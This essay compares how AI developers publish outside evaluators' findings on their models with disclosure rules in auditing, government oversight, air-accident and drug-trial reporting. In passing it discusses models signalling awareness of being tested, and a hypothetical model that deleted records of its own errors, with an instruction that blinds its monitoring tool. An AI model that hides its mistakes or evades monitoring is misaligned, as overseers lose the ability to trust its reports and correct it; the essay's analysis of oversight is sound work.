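Anthropic's redactions kept readers from checking much of the reasoning behind these figures, so METR added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It warned that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect. It also explained that much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in several ways, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. Without this caveat, readers might assume that the redacted evidence would settle the question.

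Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details could show other developers how to go faster. That is a stronger reason for secrecy than embarrassment, particularly if faster AI progress is the risk under study. But Anthropic could have qualified the phrase "not yet by a factor of 2" without disclosing those details.

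### When Apollo gave no verdict

System cards also include outside work that ends without a finding. Apollo ran preliminary tests on early snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 and saw no flagrant misalignment. But the model often mentioned that it might be in a test, so Apollo did not think it could learn much about the model's real inclinations without substantial further experiments. Because those would have taken a long time, Apollo gave no formal assessment. Anthropic included this explanation in the model's system card.

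If Anthropic had written only that Apollo had seen no flagrant misalignment, the statement would have been accurate, but readers would probably have taken it as a clean result. Anthropic also included the reason, so readers could see that Apollo had learned very little from the tests either way.

Such mentions were rare when Apollo retested Claude Opus 4 less than a year earlier. Apollo needed better experiments and more time to run them, so letting it publish separately would not have solved this problem.

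### Framing, access, timing and method

The table sorts the main differences between Anthropic's accounts and METR's by their most likely cause.

| Subject | Anthropic's account | METR's account | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed-up of research, August 2026 | "Not yet by a factor of 2" | One indicator implied 1.97, or roughly two | Framing |
| Staff survey, February 2026 | Supports a very low risk | Little evidence either way, and one missing answer counted as a "no" | Method, plus a mistake in presentation |
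| Risk from Opus 4.6 automating research | Very low, on the evidence in the report | Very low, partly because of evidence that came later | Timing |
| Training pressure on Opus 4's reasoning | Negligible at first, then possibly not | Asked for the details that led to the change | Access |
| Monitoring, August 2026 | Public version omits some examples | Weaker than the public evidence suggests | Access, and possibly framing |
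| Misalignment risk, August 2026 | Low, because of abilities, alignment and safeguards | Low, mainly because of limited abilities | Judgement about the evidence |

Only the wording of the speed-up is fairly clearly framing. The survey mistake made Anthropic's case look slightly better than it was, but it could easily have been an accident. The monitoring examples are harder to classify. Anthropic may have had good security or commercial reasons to withhold them, but leaving them out gave the public too favourable a picture, just as deliberately selecting the evidence would have. A sentence in the public report saying that the missing examples were unfavourable would have corrected most of this.

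Even when an evaluator and a developer reach the same conclusion, the evaluator's own report gives readers its reasons, its degree of confidence and some idea of what evidence readers aren't allowed to see. The report can't supply that evidence, and the evaluator still depends on what the developer tells it.

These comparisons are possible only where a developer allowed the evaluator to publish. Anthropic could have blocked the October review, and OpenAI had to approve METR's reports on several of its models. Developers may have blocked harsher reviews, so the differences here may be smaller than those in unpublished work. Anthropic did let METR publish the words "far from adequate", which is good evidence that it will tolerate severe criticism of its methods. But METR had also agreed that the risk was low, so we don't know whether Anthropic would have allowed publication if METR had judged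 the risk to be high.

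## Who publishes the examiner's findings in other audited industries

Anthropic could have blocked METR's October review but chose not to. In older audited industries, laws and professional rules usually settle these questions before the work starts. The industries differ on who writes the findings, whose document includes them, whether the examined party may edit them, and where that party's reply appears.

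| Who is examined (in the US, except where noted) | Who writes the finding | Whose document carries it | Can the examined party edit it? | Where its reply appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed companies | The auditor | The company's annual report | No | In the rest of the annual report |
| Audit firms | A public inspector | The inspector's report | No, but it can comment on a draft | In an appendix to that report |
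| Federal agencies | The Government Accountability Office | The Office's report | No, but it can comment on a draft | In the same report, beside the Office's answer |
| Aircraft makers and airlines | The National Transportation Safety Board | The Board's report | No, but it can propose findings | In the public file on the accident |
| Drug companies (worldwide) | The trial's researchers, often with the company's staff | A journal article | Often, depending on the contract | Usually nowhere, since the company could comment before publication |

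### The auditor's words in the company's report

An audit opinion appears in the audited company's own document, as Apollo's advice did in the Claude Opus 4 system card, but the company doesn't control the wording. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets American auditing standards, prescribes much of the text in *AS 3101*, its standard for an opinion without reservations. The opinion comes first, followed by its basis, which includes a statement that management is responsible for the accounts and the auditor for the opinion. The audit firm signs and gives the year it began auditing the company.

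An auditor with reservations can use one of three other standard forms: a qualified opinion, which approves the accounts except for a stated problem; an adverse opinion, which rejects them; or a disclaimer, which means the auditor could not form an opinion. AI evaluators have no agreed equivalents. Apollo in effect gave a disclaimer on Claude Opus 4.6, but needed a paragraph to explain this because there was no label readers would have recognised.

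Standard wording is hard for a company to distort, but it also tells investors very little, since most companies get the same text. In 2017, the PCAOB therefore adopted a rule requiring auditors to describe critical audit matters, the warnings about difficult judgements that Kachelmeier and colleagues tested on readers. Under the rule, a critical audit matter is one that:

- the auditor raised, or should have raised, with the audit committee (the directors who oversee the audit);
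- relates to accounts or disclosures important enough to matter to investors;
- involved especially challenging, subjective or complex judgement by the auditor.

The auditor must identify each critical audit matter, explain why it was critical, describe how the audit dealt with it and point to the relevant accounts. The PCAOB expects most audits to have at least one, so reporting one is less embarrassing, as investors see them in the reports of healthy companies too. The rule exempts some organisations, including most investment funds and some newly listed companies.

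For the accounting model, an evaluator might write, "The developer told us that retraining stopped the deletions, but we could not confirm this because we did not have access to the retrained version." This caveat is as useful as any the developer could add, and it comes from someone with no stake in the launch.

Auditors can't use a critical audit matter to play down their own responsibility. They are not expected to reveal non-public information about the company, but may do so when needed to explain why a matter was critical or how they dealt with it. METR had less freedom in its October assessment of Anthropic's research, because Anthropic could remove the evidence METR had found most informative.

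### Reading the text around the opinion

A company could still undermine an honest audit opinion with what it writes elsewhere in the annual report. PCAOB's *AS 2710* requires the auditor to read the rest of the report and consider whether the information, or the way the company presents it, is materially inconsistent with the accounts. If the company's text is at fault, the auditor asks for a revision. If the company refuses, the auditor tells the audit committee and considers stronger measures, such as describing the inconsistency in the audit report, refusing to let the company print the opinion, or resigning.

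A similar duty would have been useful for the Claude Opus 4 card, where Anthropic left Apollo's advice out of its summary on alignment. An evaluator with a duty to consider how its findings are presented would have had good reason to ask Anthropic to mention the advice there. If Anthropic had refused, Apollo could have withdrawn permission to quote it, but readers would then have lost the warning altogether.

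Auditors don't have to verify the text surrounding the accounts, so an evaluator following the same rule would not have had to check whether the missing dataset explained Apollo's findings. The rules call for a milder response when an auditor notices a false statement that doesn't conflict with the accounts. The auditor discusses it with the company, may suggest that the company consult its lawyers, and informs the audit committee in writing if the error remains. The PCAOB acknowledges that the auditor may not have the expertise to judge such a statement.

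### Consent to be quoted

American securities law gives experts some control over how companies use their names. A company selling securities to the public usually has to file a registration statement describing the business and the offer. If the statement quotes or summarises an expert's report, eCFR's *Consents required in special cases* requires the company to also file the expert's written consent to that quotation or summary. The underlying law, reproduced in PwC's *SEC 2400 Accountants*, names accountants, engineers and appraisers but also covers anyone "whose profession gives authority to a statement made by him".

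Experts have a strong reason to read the passage before consenting to it, because investors can sue them if it turns out to be misleading. OpenAI says it shows evaluators any summary of their work that it plans to publish, but it keeps the final say. A consent rule would let evaluators refuse to have the summary published.

Companies can avoid the consent rule by presenting the expert's conclusion as their own. PwC's *Section 233. Rule 436* reproduces guidance from staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, on how a company divides the price of an acquisition among the assets acquired. The company needs the outside expert's consent if it attributes the figures to the expert, but not if it says that management produced them after considering the expert's report.

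The same gap would matter for system cards. A card that said "The evaluator concluded that the model hides its mistakes" would require the evaluator's consent, but one that said "After outside testing, we concluded that the model hides its mistakes" probably would not. A rule for AI should therefore cover any passage that relies on an identifiable outside evaluation, even if the developer presents the conclusion as its own.

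Liability can also make experts refuse to be quoted. For years, an exemption let companies print credit ratings in these filings without the rating agencies' consent. Congress repealed it in 2010, which exposed the agencies to lawsuits as experts. The large agencies refused consent, and the market for new public securities backed by loans briefly stalled. The SEC's staff then allowed issuers to leave the ratings out. A small nonprofit evaluator might also refuse consent if it faced lawsuits over every quoted sentence. A right to consent may therefore work better for AI evaluators if it does not immediately bring the full liability that auditors bear.

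### When an auditor leaves

A company could try to escape an awkward opinion by changing auditors. American companies must disclose a change within four business days, and Cooley's *Auditor Changes and Disagreements Disclosure* advises them to state plainly whether the auditor resigned, was dismissed or declined to stand again. The company must also disclose certain disagreements with the auditor from its last two financial years and the months since. Sidley's *Down for the Account* explains that these include disputes over accounting principles, disclosure or audit scope that the auditor would have mentioned in its report if left unresolved.

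When a company changes auditors, it must ask the departing auditor for a letter stating whether the auditor agrees with the company's account of the change. According to SEC staff guidance in PwC's *Section 214. Item 4.01 Changes in Registrant's Certifying Accountant*, a company that can't get the letter should say that the auditor declined to provide one.

Developers could copy this rule with little effort. When an evaluator that tested an early snapshot doesn't test the released model, the developer would give the reason in the system card and include a line from the evaluator saying whether it agrees. Readers of the Claude Opus 4 card would have learned why Apollo had not repeated its tests before the release. A developer that dropped an evaluator after a harsh finding would also have to disclose the change, making it harder to look for a more lenient one.

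### Auditors have failed too

These rules have not prevented serious failures by auditors whose clients pay them. Arthur Andersen, one of the world's largest accounting firms, audited the energy company Enron, which collapsed in 2001 after hiding large debts. Andersen collapsed the following year. It had audited so many companies that the SEC made a special rule, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Written consents*, that let its former clients file without its consent.

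In a smaller case in 2024, the SEC barred the auditor BF Borgers for failing to follow auditing standards in work used in more than 1,500 filings. Its clients had to find new auditors and disclose the change, according to Securities Lawyer 101. Investors had read signed opinions in the proper form, but many of the audits behind them were unreliable.

An auditor can sign its report and control the text, and still do poor work. In response to the Enron scandal, the United States created a body to inspect auditors' work.

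### How the PCAOB reports on audit firms

Congress created the PCAOB after the scandals at Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom (Ho, 2026, *PCAOB Chairman Logothetis Plans Overhaul of Audit Inspections to Protect Investors*). The PCAOB inspects the largest audit firms every year. According to its *2025 Inspection Procedures*, PCAOB staff choose which audits to examine, and the firm cannot limit or influence the selection. The inspectors read the audit files and interview the auditors. If they suspect a problem, they discuss it with the firm and then describe it in writing. The firm can respond in writing before the PCAOB decides whether to publish the finding.

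The public version of PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Ernst & Young LLP* (2026) omits parts of the full report, and a notice on the cover cites the law that requires the omissions. In 3 of the 64 audits they reviewed, the inspectors found that the firm had lacked sufficient evidence for its opinion. An appendix contains the firm's response to the draft, except for anything the PCAOB agreed to keep confidential.

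The inspectors also write the caveats. They warn that a deficiency doesn't necessarily mean that the company's accounts were wrong or that the audit firm has left the problem unfixed. They also warn that their sample doesn't represent the firm's work as a whole, because they chose 48 of the 64 audits for seeming risky or having other features of interest. In AI reports, developers often add similar caveats themselves, saying that they have since fixed a fault or that a scenario was designed to provoke bad behaviour. Readers have more reason to trust such a caveat when it comes from the examiner, who gains nothing by softening the finding.

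Giving a firm the right to reply to findings doesn't ensure that its reply will be informative. Thomson Reuters' *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* describes a response in which Grant Thornton said that it had carefully considered each matter and taken all the steps that PCAOB standards required. Readers could not tell from this which findings the firm accepted or what it had done about them. They would learn no more from an AI developer that wrote "we take these findings seriously."

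### What stays private, and for how long

The PCAOB publishes the problems it finds in individual audits but doesn't name the audited companies, so readers see "Issuer A" and usually its industry. Its criticisms of a firm's quality control, the systems meant to keep all its audits sound, stay private at first. Under *15 USC 7214* (OpenJurist), they remain private if the firm addresses them to the PCAOB's satisfaction within 12 months of the report.

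This gives the firm a good reason to fix the problem, since doing so keeps the criticism private. If it doesn't, the PCAOB publishes the missing pages. It did this in March 2026, for example, when a firm had not dealt with some of its quality-control problems in time, according to the PCAOB (2026).

The process can take far longer than 12 months, because the firm and the PCAOB may keep negotiating over whether the fixes are good enough, and the firm can ask the SEC to review the decision. *PCAOB Criticizes EY for Quality Control Issues Third Time in a Row* (Ho, 2025) reported that criticisms of Ernst & Young from the 2020 inspection came out only in March 2025. The firm had checked whether its managers were reporting their personal financial interests, which could compromise their independence from clients. Of the managers it sampled, 26% had failed to report some. The figure had been 46%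 in 2018 and 32% in 2019, so the firm was improving, but investors learned of the 2020 result about five years late.

Late publication is also easy to misread. PCAOB's *Board Statement Regarding Publication of Inspection Report Quality Control Criticisms* explains that it means the firm did too little about particular criticisms in the year after the report. Publication isn't a broad judgement on the firm and doesn't reflect what the firm has done since.

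The PCAOB also chooses how to frame its findings. In *Seeing Through the Regulatory Looking Glass*, a PCAOB board member points out that the law leaves the form and content of the public reports mostly to the board. Its early members decided to publish only some kinds of deficiency and to leave the audited companies unnamed. A later board expanded the list of deficiencies. The audit firms could not veto these choices, but investors still saw only some of the deficiencies.

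### A suspiciously good year

The Ernst & Young report also shows why it matters who examines the examiner. The inspectors found serious deficiencies in 22 of 59 audits in 2023 (37%), 18 of 64 in 2024 (28%) and 3 of 64 in 2025 (5%). CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) estimated a chance of about 1 in 6,000 that luck alone explained the latest improvement.

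That calculation makes luck an unlikely explanation, but it can't show whether the auditors got better, the inspectors looked at different things, or the inspectors became more lenient. The PCAOB warns that its results are not necessarily comparable from year to year. It had also just gone through threats to its existence, salary cuts and the replacement of nearly all its members, according to CFO Brew's *PCAOB chair charts new course for audit inspections*. This doesn't prove that the inspections became more lenient, but political pressure on an examiner can affect its findings even when those it examines can't edit them.

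*PCAOB Inspection Reports*, from the audit firms' trade body, the CAQ, cites a survey in which 80% of investors agreed that performance figures "without sufficient context" are not adequate for judging a firm or an audit. Few people would disagree with that wording, but the point is fair. Readers of the 2025 figure need to know that the inspections may have changed, just as readers of the 2024 figure needed to know that the sample was weighted towards risky audits.

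The PCAOB now plans to focus its inspections more sharply on firms' quality-control systems, Logothetis said in *PCAOB Chairman Logothetis Delivers Remarks at USC SEC Financial Reporting Conference*. In the PCAOB's *Confidence in the Capital Markets*, a board member supports more attention to quality control but hesitates to abandon the present approach to individual audits, which may have done the most to improve them. The PCAOB publishes its findings about individual audits from the start but may never publish its criticisms of quality control. Unless the PCAOB or Congress also changes the reporting rules, investors could get less information even if inspections improve.

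### The Government Accountability Office's reply to the reply

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) examines federal agencies and programmes for the US Congress. It normally sends the agency a draft report, and the law gives the agency at most 30 days to comment unless it shows that more time is needed and would make the report more accurate. The agency can't stop publication by refusing to answer. The GAO prints the agency's written comments in its report and responds to them, so a reader can see the finding, the objection and the GAO's reason for accepting or rejecting the objection together.

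The law also requires the GAO to disclose and explain any significant change it makes to a finding, conclusion or recommendation because of the agency's comments. This rule would work very well for AI reviews because it lets an examiner correct mistakes without hiding the developer's influence on the report. METR did something similar voluntarily when it reported in a footnote how many issues an earlier version of its pilot review had listed. Under the GAO's rule, readers would also learn which conclusions had changed.

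If the developer of the accounting model persuaded the evaluator to replace "deleted records of its own errors" with "removed log entries", nobody outside a normal confidential review would know. Under the GAO's rule, the evaluator would have to publish the change and the reason for it if the change significantly altered the finding. The evaluator could easily explain the change if 20 of the 24 deleted entries were duplicates, but would probably refuse to make it if the developer merely disliked the phrase.

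The agency must also tell Congress within 180 days what it has done about the GAO's recommendations. AI developers have no general duty like this, and the Belfer Center found no specific public response to 86% of the serious findings it examined. A written answer would let readers tell whether a developer disputed a finding or ignored it, though it wouldn't prove that the developer had fixed anything.

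### Manufacturers inside an air-accident investigation

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States. It can't know every aircraft as well as the manufacturer does, so it invites manufacturers, airlines and others with useful technical knowledge to join the investigation as "parties". Their engineers help gather and check the facts. The NTSB excludes lawyers, insurers and anyone representing people seeking compensation.

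NTSB staff draft the report, and the Board's members vote on it. The parties to an investigation don't help write the analysis, but they can submit proposed findings, which go into the public file. A party can later petition the Board to reconsider, but must offer new evidence or show that the findings are mistaken.

This arrangement deals well with the claim that only the developer knows enough to explain a result, because a company can help an investigation without controlling the report. Anthropic's knowledge of the missing dataset would have been very useful to an investigation of the Claude Opus 4 snapshot, just as Boeing's engineers are useful in investigating a Boeing aircraft.

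During the investigation, the NTSB also controls what parties tell the public. In June 2024, it sanctioned Boeing for giving reporters non-public information about a panel that blew out of an Alaska Airlines aircraft in flight, along with its own analysis of the cause. The NTSB cut off Boeing's access to the investigation's records and barred it from questioning witnesses at the public hearing. With a new AI model, the developer's explanation often reaches reporters before the evaluator has published anything.

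Manufacturers still have a serious conflict of interest. *Safety in the Skies*, a 2000 RAND report, warned that parties facing large lawsuits might try to steer an investigation, and urged the NTSB to draw more on independent experts. Courts may not admit the NTSB's reports as evidence in suits for damages, which lowers the stakes a little and helps the NTSB get candid information. Financial audit instead relies on the threat of lawsuits to make auditors careful. AI policy will have to choose between these approaches, or impose liability for some statements and protect others.

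### Drug companies and the right to publish

Drug trials are the closest match to AI evaluations done under contract to the developer. A drug company often pays outside researchers to test its product, supplies the drug and may hold the data. Its contract with them may also give it a say over what they publish.

In *Constraints on Publication Rights in Industry-Initiated Clinical Trials*, Gøtzsche, Hróbjartsson and colleagues (2006) examined the confidential protocols, or plans written before a trial begins, of 44 company-initiated trials. Ethics committees in Copenhagen and Frederiksberg had approved the trials in 1994 and 1995. Forty of the protocols (91%) placed some constraint on the researchers' right to publish. In 22 (50%), the company owned the data, had to approve the manuscript, or both. None of the published articles mentioned these constraints. A sample of protocols from 2004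 contained similar terms.

The results don't show how often companies used their powers, since researchers may have published what they wanted in many of these trials. But readers couldn't know that a company could have stopped an article. OpenAI's evaluators have sometimes been more open with readers. METR, for example, began some of its reports by stating that OpenAI had to approve the text.

*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) measured how far the published record differed from the complete one. It covered 74 trials of 12 antidepressants that companies had registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Companies seeking approval for a drug must send the FDA their protocols and results, including unfavourable ones, so the FDA could judge each trial by the main outcome chosen in advance.

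| The FDA's judgement | Trials | Published in agreement with the FDA | Published as though positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | Not applicable | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

In the journals, 48 of 51 published trials appeared positive (94%), while the FDA considered 38 of 74 positive (51%). If the same trials had gone unpublished but the journals had reported the rest as the FDA saw them, 37 of 51 would have looked positive (73%). The journals presented another 11 as positive, which raised the share to 94%. Counted in this order, leaving trials out and describing them favourably each accounted for about half of the gap.

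The drugs worked better than a placebo on average, but the journals made them look about a third more effective than the FDA's data did. Turner and colleagues could not tell whether results were missing because companies had withheld them, researchers had never submitted them, or journals had rejected them, so a missing finding alone doesn't show that the sponsor suppressed it.

No comparable study exists for AI because nobody holds the equivalent of the FDA's files. Researchers can count the outside evaluations that developers cite in system cards, but they have no complete list of evaluations to compare them with. The 11 reworded trials suggest that even a complete list would not be enough. Somebody independent would also need to know what each test set out to measure and what it found, because spin easily sways later readers.

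### What the reforms changed

Medical journals and governments have since made it harder to hide a trial. From 2005, leading journals refused to publish trials that researchers had not entered in a public register before enrolling patients. Each entry includes the trial's main outcome, so readers can see when a trial goes unpublished or its authors emphasise a different result. A 2007 American law also required results from many trials to be posted on a government website, ClinicalTrials.gov, normally within a year of collecting the main data.

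The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, which sets widely used rules for authors, tells researchers to avoid agreements that interfere with their access to the data or their ability to analyse and publish it independently. Journals may ask who designed the study, analysed it and decided to publish it. The ClinicalTrials.gov form includes a question about whether an agreement restricts the lead researcher from discussing the results, and one standard answer is that the company can delay publication by up to 60 days but cannot require changes. AI developers could disclose their publication terms in the same way, by choosing from a few fixed options, so that readers can compare them.

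In a 2022 follow-up, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues found that reporting had improved. They examined 30 trials of four newer antidepressants, 15 of which the FDA had judged negative or questionable. Journals had reported 7 of those 15 (47%) in agreement with the FDA, compared with 3 of 36 (8%) in the original study. The journals still exaggerated the drugs' benefit, but by about half as much as before. It isn't certain that the reforms caused the improvement, because the newer study covered few drugs and other medical practices had changed too.

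Compliance has also been patchy. In *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) found that of 4,209 trials due to post results under the American law, only 41% had done so on time and 64% had done so at all. The government could have imposed large daily fines but had not yet fined anyone. Still, the register made it possible for DeVito and colleagues to count the missing results.

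### What AI developers and evaluators could adopt

Developers and evaluators could adopt several of these rules through a contract or a policy alone. A developer could promise to get an evaluator's consent before summarising its work, print the evaluator's objections if the two disagree, and explain why an evaluator did not return. An evaluator could list in its report any significant changes it made in response to the developer's comments.

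A register would help most with findings that are never published. Evaluators often have to keep the existence of an unreleased model secret, but they could file a sealed entry with a neutral body when testing starts, recording the date, the question and the planned tests. The body would make the entry public when the developer released the model or after a fixed period, whichever came first. If no results were published, outsiders could at least ask why.

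Kalkar and colleagues combine some of these ideas. They want the company to either correct the problems found or give reasons for disagreeing. The evaluator would then retest any correction and check that it had not caused new faults. A separate expert panel would consider technical disputes, and unresolved ones would stay visible in the assessment record. For Claude Opus 4, the record would have shown Anthropic's explanation and that nobody outside the company had yet tested it.

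### What AI still lacks

Auditors can give a standard opinion because accounting rules specify how to measure revenue, debts and assets. These rules leave plenty of room for argument, but an auditor and a company can usually agree on which rule they are arguing about. AI evaluators have no settled standard for how much deception is acceptable, how artificial a scenario may be, or what evidence would justify calling a risk "very low". A signed statement that a risk report "presents fairly" a model's dangers would sound like an audit opinion but wouldn't be based on settled standards.

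AI developers also have few legal duties to let outsiders examine them. Several of the recent American laws that Kalkar and colleagues list mainly define who counts as an evaluator. California passed a law in September 2026 under which the state will recognise qualified evaluators, but companies don't have to use one. Connecticut is setting up a trial scheme with up to five approved evaluators. Companies that pass can use the result to support their case in civil lawsuits, which gives them a reason to take part but also to want a lenient examiner. A bill introduced in Congress in July 2026 would require the largest developers to be assessed every six months.

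Liability is equally unsettled. A federal draft from June 2026 would license evaluators and protect them from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. The rating agencies' refusal to accept liability suggests that this protection might encourage more organisations to do evaluations and report unwelcome findings. But evaluators that could not be sued for carelessness would need another incentive to do the work well. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB, with the power to withdraw an evaluator's accreditation. The unexplained drop in audit deficiencies in 2025 suggests that this body would need clear, stable methods and protection from political pressure.

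Models also change much faster than accounts. An audit opinion on a company's 2025 accounts covers a year that has ended, so it doesn't go out of date when the company changes its business in 2026. But a developer can change a model, its tools or its safeguards at any time. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks.

This makes the PCAOB's 12 months of conditional secrecy too long for AI, although the principle is sound. A developer could reasonably keep a dangerous weakness private while fixing it. But if it could do so for a year, many customers might have moved to another model before they learned of the problem. A better deadline would be a few weeks, with the basic finding published sooner if the developer released the model before an outsider had confirmed the fix.

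## What evaluators may publish, and who decides on cuts

Developers and evaluators mostly settle publication rights in contracts that outsiders never see. Some of this bargaining became public in autumn 2026 because Anthropic and OpenAI had promised evaluators the freedom to publish, but their negotiators were reportedly slower to grant it.

### From promises to contracts

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in an essay that every leading AI company give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company followed its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trained them. In the passage, quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), Amodei compares the evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks and commits Anthropic to the plan whatever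 its rivals do.

Amodei also said that evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". According to Reuters, OpenAI promised them "editorial independence" days later. Both phrases are ambiguous. A company could let an evaluator publish every key finding but remove the supporting evidence, and "editorial independence" could apply to the conclusions alone or to the whole text.

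On 18 September, Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture's staff would try to make Anthropic's newest models misbehave, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years and that Anthropic would pay for the work directly. Anthropic acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better, but neither existed yet. Accenture was the largest corporate user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so it would probably fail the AI Evaluator Forum's condition that embedded evaluators do no other significant business with the company they evaluate. Stanciuc also noted that no standards specified what embedded evaluators must report.

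On 13 October, Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Its sources were two unnamed people familiar with the talks. According to their timeline in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026), both companies wanted strict control until at least 5 October, but by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on.

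The companies feared that evaluators working in their offices could take secrets to rivals. One of the sources told Reuters that the ideas under discussion included having company employees observe the evaluators, and banning evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. These measures would protect secrets without changing the reports, but employees may be less candid with an evaluator while a colleague watches. If the ban applied to whole organisations, it would also prevent one group from comparing several companies from the inside, and few groups are qualified to do this work.

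Anthropic replied that the account did not fit all of its work. It said that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods, reached their own findings and decided what to publish, but that it kept a right to review and approve reports by new firms while those firms learned how its models worked. This partly confirms the account and suggests that Accenture, as a newcomer, had less freedom than METR. New firms may well make more mistakes, but Anthropic could correct these by commenting on drafts and would not need a right to approve the reports.

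OpenAI replied that it did not want to approve whole reports. It said it usually removed confidential details and let evaluators disclose when it had made large cuts. The contract excerpts it published in 2025 gave it more control, requiring its written approval for any text. It also had more control in June 2026, when its communications and legal team had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI may have changed its policy over the summer, or different evaluators may have had different terms.

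### What Anthropic announced on 15 October

Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. It said evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. It also said it had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

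News outlets described the new terms differently. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, told French readers that six METR evaluators could publish their conclusions without a company veto, under a headline saying that Anthropic could not silence them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) opened by reporting that Anthropic had kept the authority to require redactions of certain sensitive findings. The two accounts are compatible, because a company can give up the power to block a conclusion and still cut the details behind it. But someone who read only one of them would have misjudged how free METR was.

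Gyges had argued a month earlier that METR could not be a meaningful check on Anthropic, because it had too few staff, was too close to the company, and had only authority that Anthropic could revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some AI company employees. Gyges thinks the independence rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR, since accountants who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would have a conflict of interest.

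The criticism about authority matters most for publication. Anthropic can presumably still end the arrangement, but now that it has been publicly announced, people would notice if METR's reports stopped. In METR's pilot exercise with four companies earlier in 2026, any of them could have withdrawn without the public learning of it. The announcement therefore gives METR some protection, although it is much weaker than a bank supervisor's legal right to stay.

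Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's two reports of 5 November. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made cuts and whether any of METR's findings depended significantly on the missing material. These terms were better for readers than those for METR's October review, which Anthropic could have blocked. Amodei had promised freedom to publish "key findings", and METR did publish its main conclusions. Anthropic therefore arguably kept the promise, even though it cut most of the key evidence from one of the reports.

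OpenAI reached its own agreements with four embedded assessors in November. The agreement with Apollo rules out redactions requested only because a finding is unfavourable. This addresses the risk that a company will use secrecy as a pretext for removing such findings, though someone still has to decide when a request is a pretext.

### Five rules applied to one report

Suppose the evaluator of the accounting model drafts a report with three sensitive passages:

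- An embarrassing finding: the snapshot deleted records of its own errors in 24 of 200 runs, and the developer's staff had noticed the problem a month earlier.
- A trade secret: the developer trained the model on 40,000 chips for 70 days.
- A dangerous detail: the exact instruction that makes the company's monitoring tool ignore a deletion.

The table lists five possible rules, from most to least restrictive, and what readers would probably see under each if the developer used all the power the rule gave it.

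| Rule | What the developer may do | Embarrassing finding | Trade secret | Dangerous detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veto | Block the whole report | Nothing, since no report appears | Nothing | Nothing |
| Approval | Withhold permission until the text changes | "The snapshot removed log entries in some runs" | Nothing, perhaps with no mark to show the cut | Nothing, perhaps with no mark to show the cut |
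| Redaction of listed categories | Cut only commercial secrets and dangerous details | The full finding | A gap | A gap |
| Comment within a deadline | Object, after which the evaluator decides | The full finding, perhaps with the developer's reply | Whatever the evaluator decides to keep | Whatever the evaluator decides to keep |
| No review | Nothing before publication | The full finding | The full detail, unless the evaluator realises it is secret | The full detail, unless the evaluator realises it is dangerous |

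A developer whose approval is required can veto a report by withholding it. In practice, readers are more likely to see a report under an approval rule than under a veto alone, because the developer can ask for changes it would accept. But an edited report can mislead readers more than a blocked one. Readers won't change their opinion of a model because of a report they have never heard of, but the phrase "removed log entries in some runs" might reassure them about a model that was hiding its mistakes.

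Redaction by category would produce the best report here, since readers would lose only the two details they don't need. However, the result depends on how the contract defines the categories. If the developer may cut "any non-public information", as Anthropic could in November, it could also cut the embarrassing finding, because that isn't public either. A narrower list would cover only information that would help a competitor build a model or an attacker cause harm. The contract could also state that a finding about how the model behaves never counts as a trade secret.

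With a careful evaluator, a right to comment would work nearly as well as a right to require cuts. If the developer points out that a draft reveals the number of chips or an instruction that defeats the monitoring tool, the evaluator has no reason to print that detail. METR did much the same when it shared a courtesy draft of its *Frontier Risk Report*, although the companies had already approved the non-public facts the report could use.

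Without any review, an evaluator could publish something dangerous by mistake, for instance because it may not know that other customers use the same monitoring tool. So even people who want evaluators to have complete editorial freedom have good reason to want the developer to see a draft first.

### Access in exchange for cuts

The less control a developer has over a report, the fewer secrets it may be willing to show the evaluator. Suppose the developer has 20 documents about whether its retraining worked. If it can cut secrets from the report, it shows the evaluator all 20 and then removes the contents of 12. Readers see the contents of the other 8 and a conclusion based on all 20. If it can't make cuts, it shows the evaluator only 5, and readers see all 5 and a conclusion based on them.

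Readers are better off with the first arrangement if they trust the evaluator and the evaluator can tell them how the other 12 documents affected its conclusion. If the evaluator can't, readers may be worse off, because the developer might have left in the 8 documents most favorable to itself.

Embedded evaluation makes this trade-off more important, because evaluators inside a company see more confidential information. For its November assessment, METR saw measurements from several stages of training, figures on computing power use, test scores for internal models and forecasts for a future model, and it interviewed staff. Developers would be unlikely to show an outsider all this without some right to keep parts of it private.

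### When the secret is also the evidence

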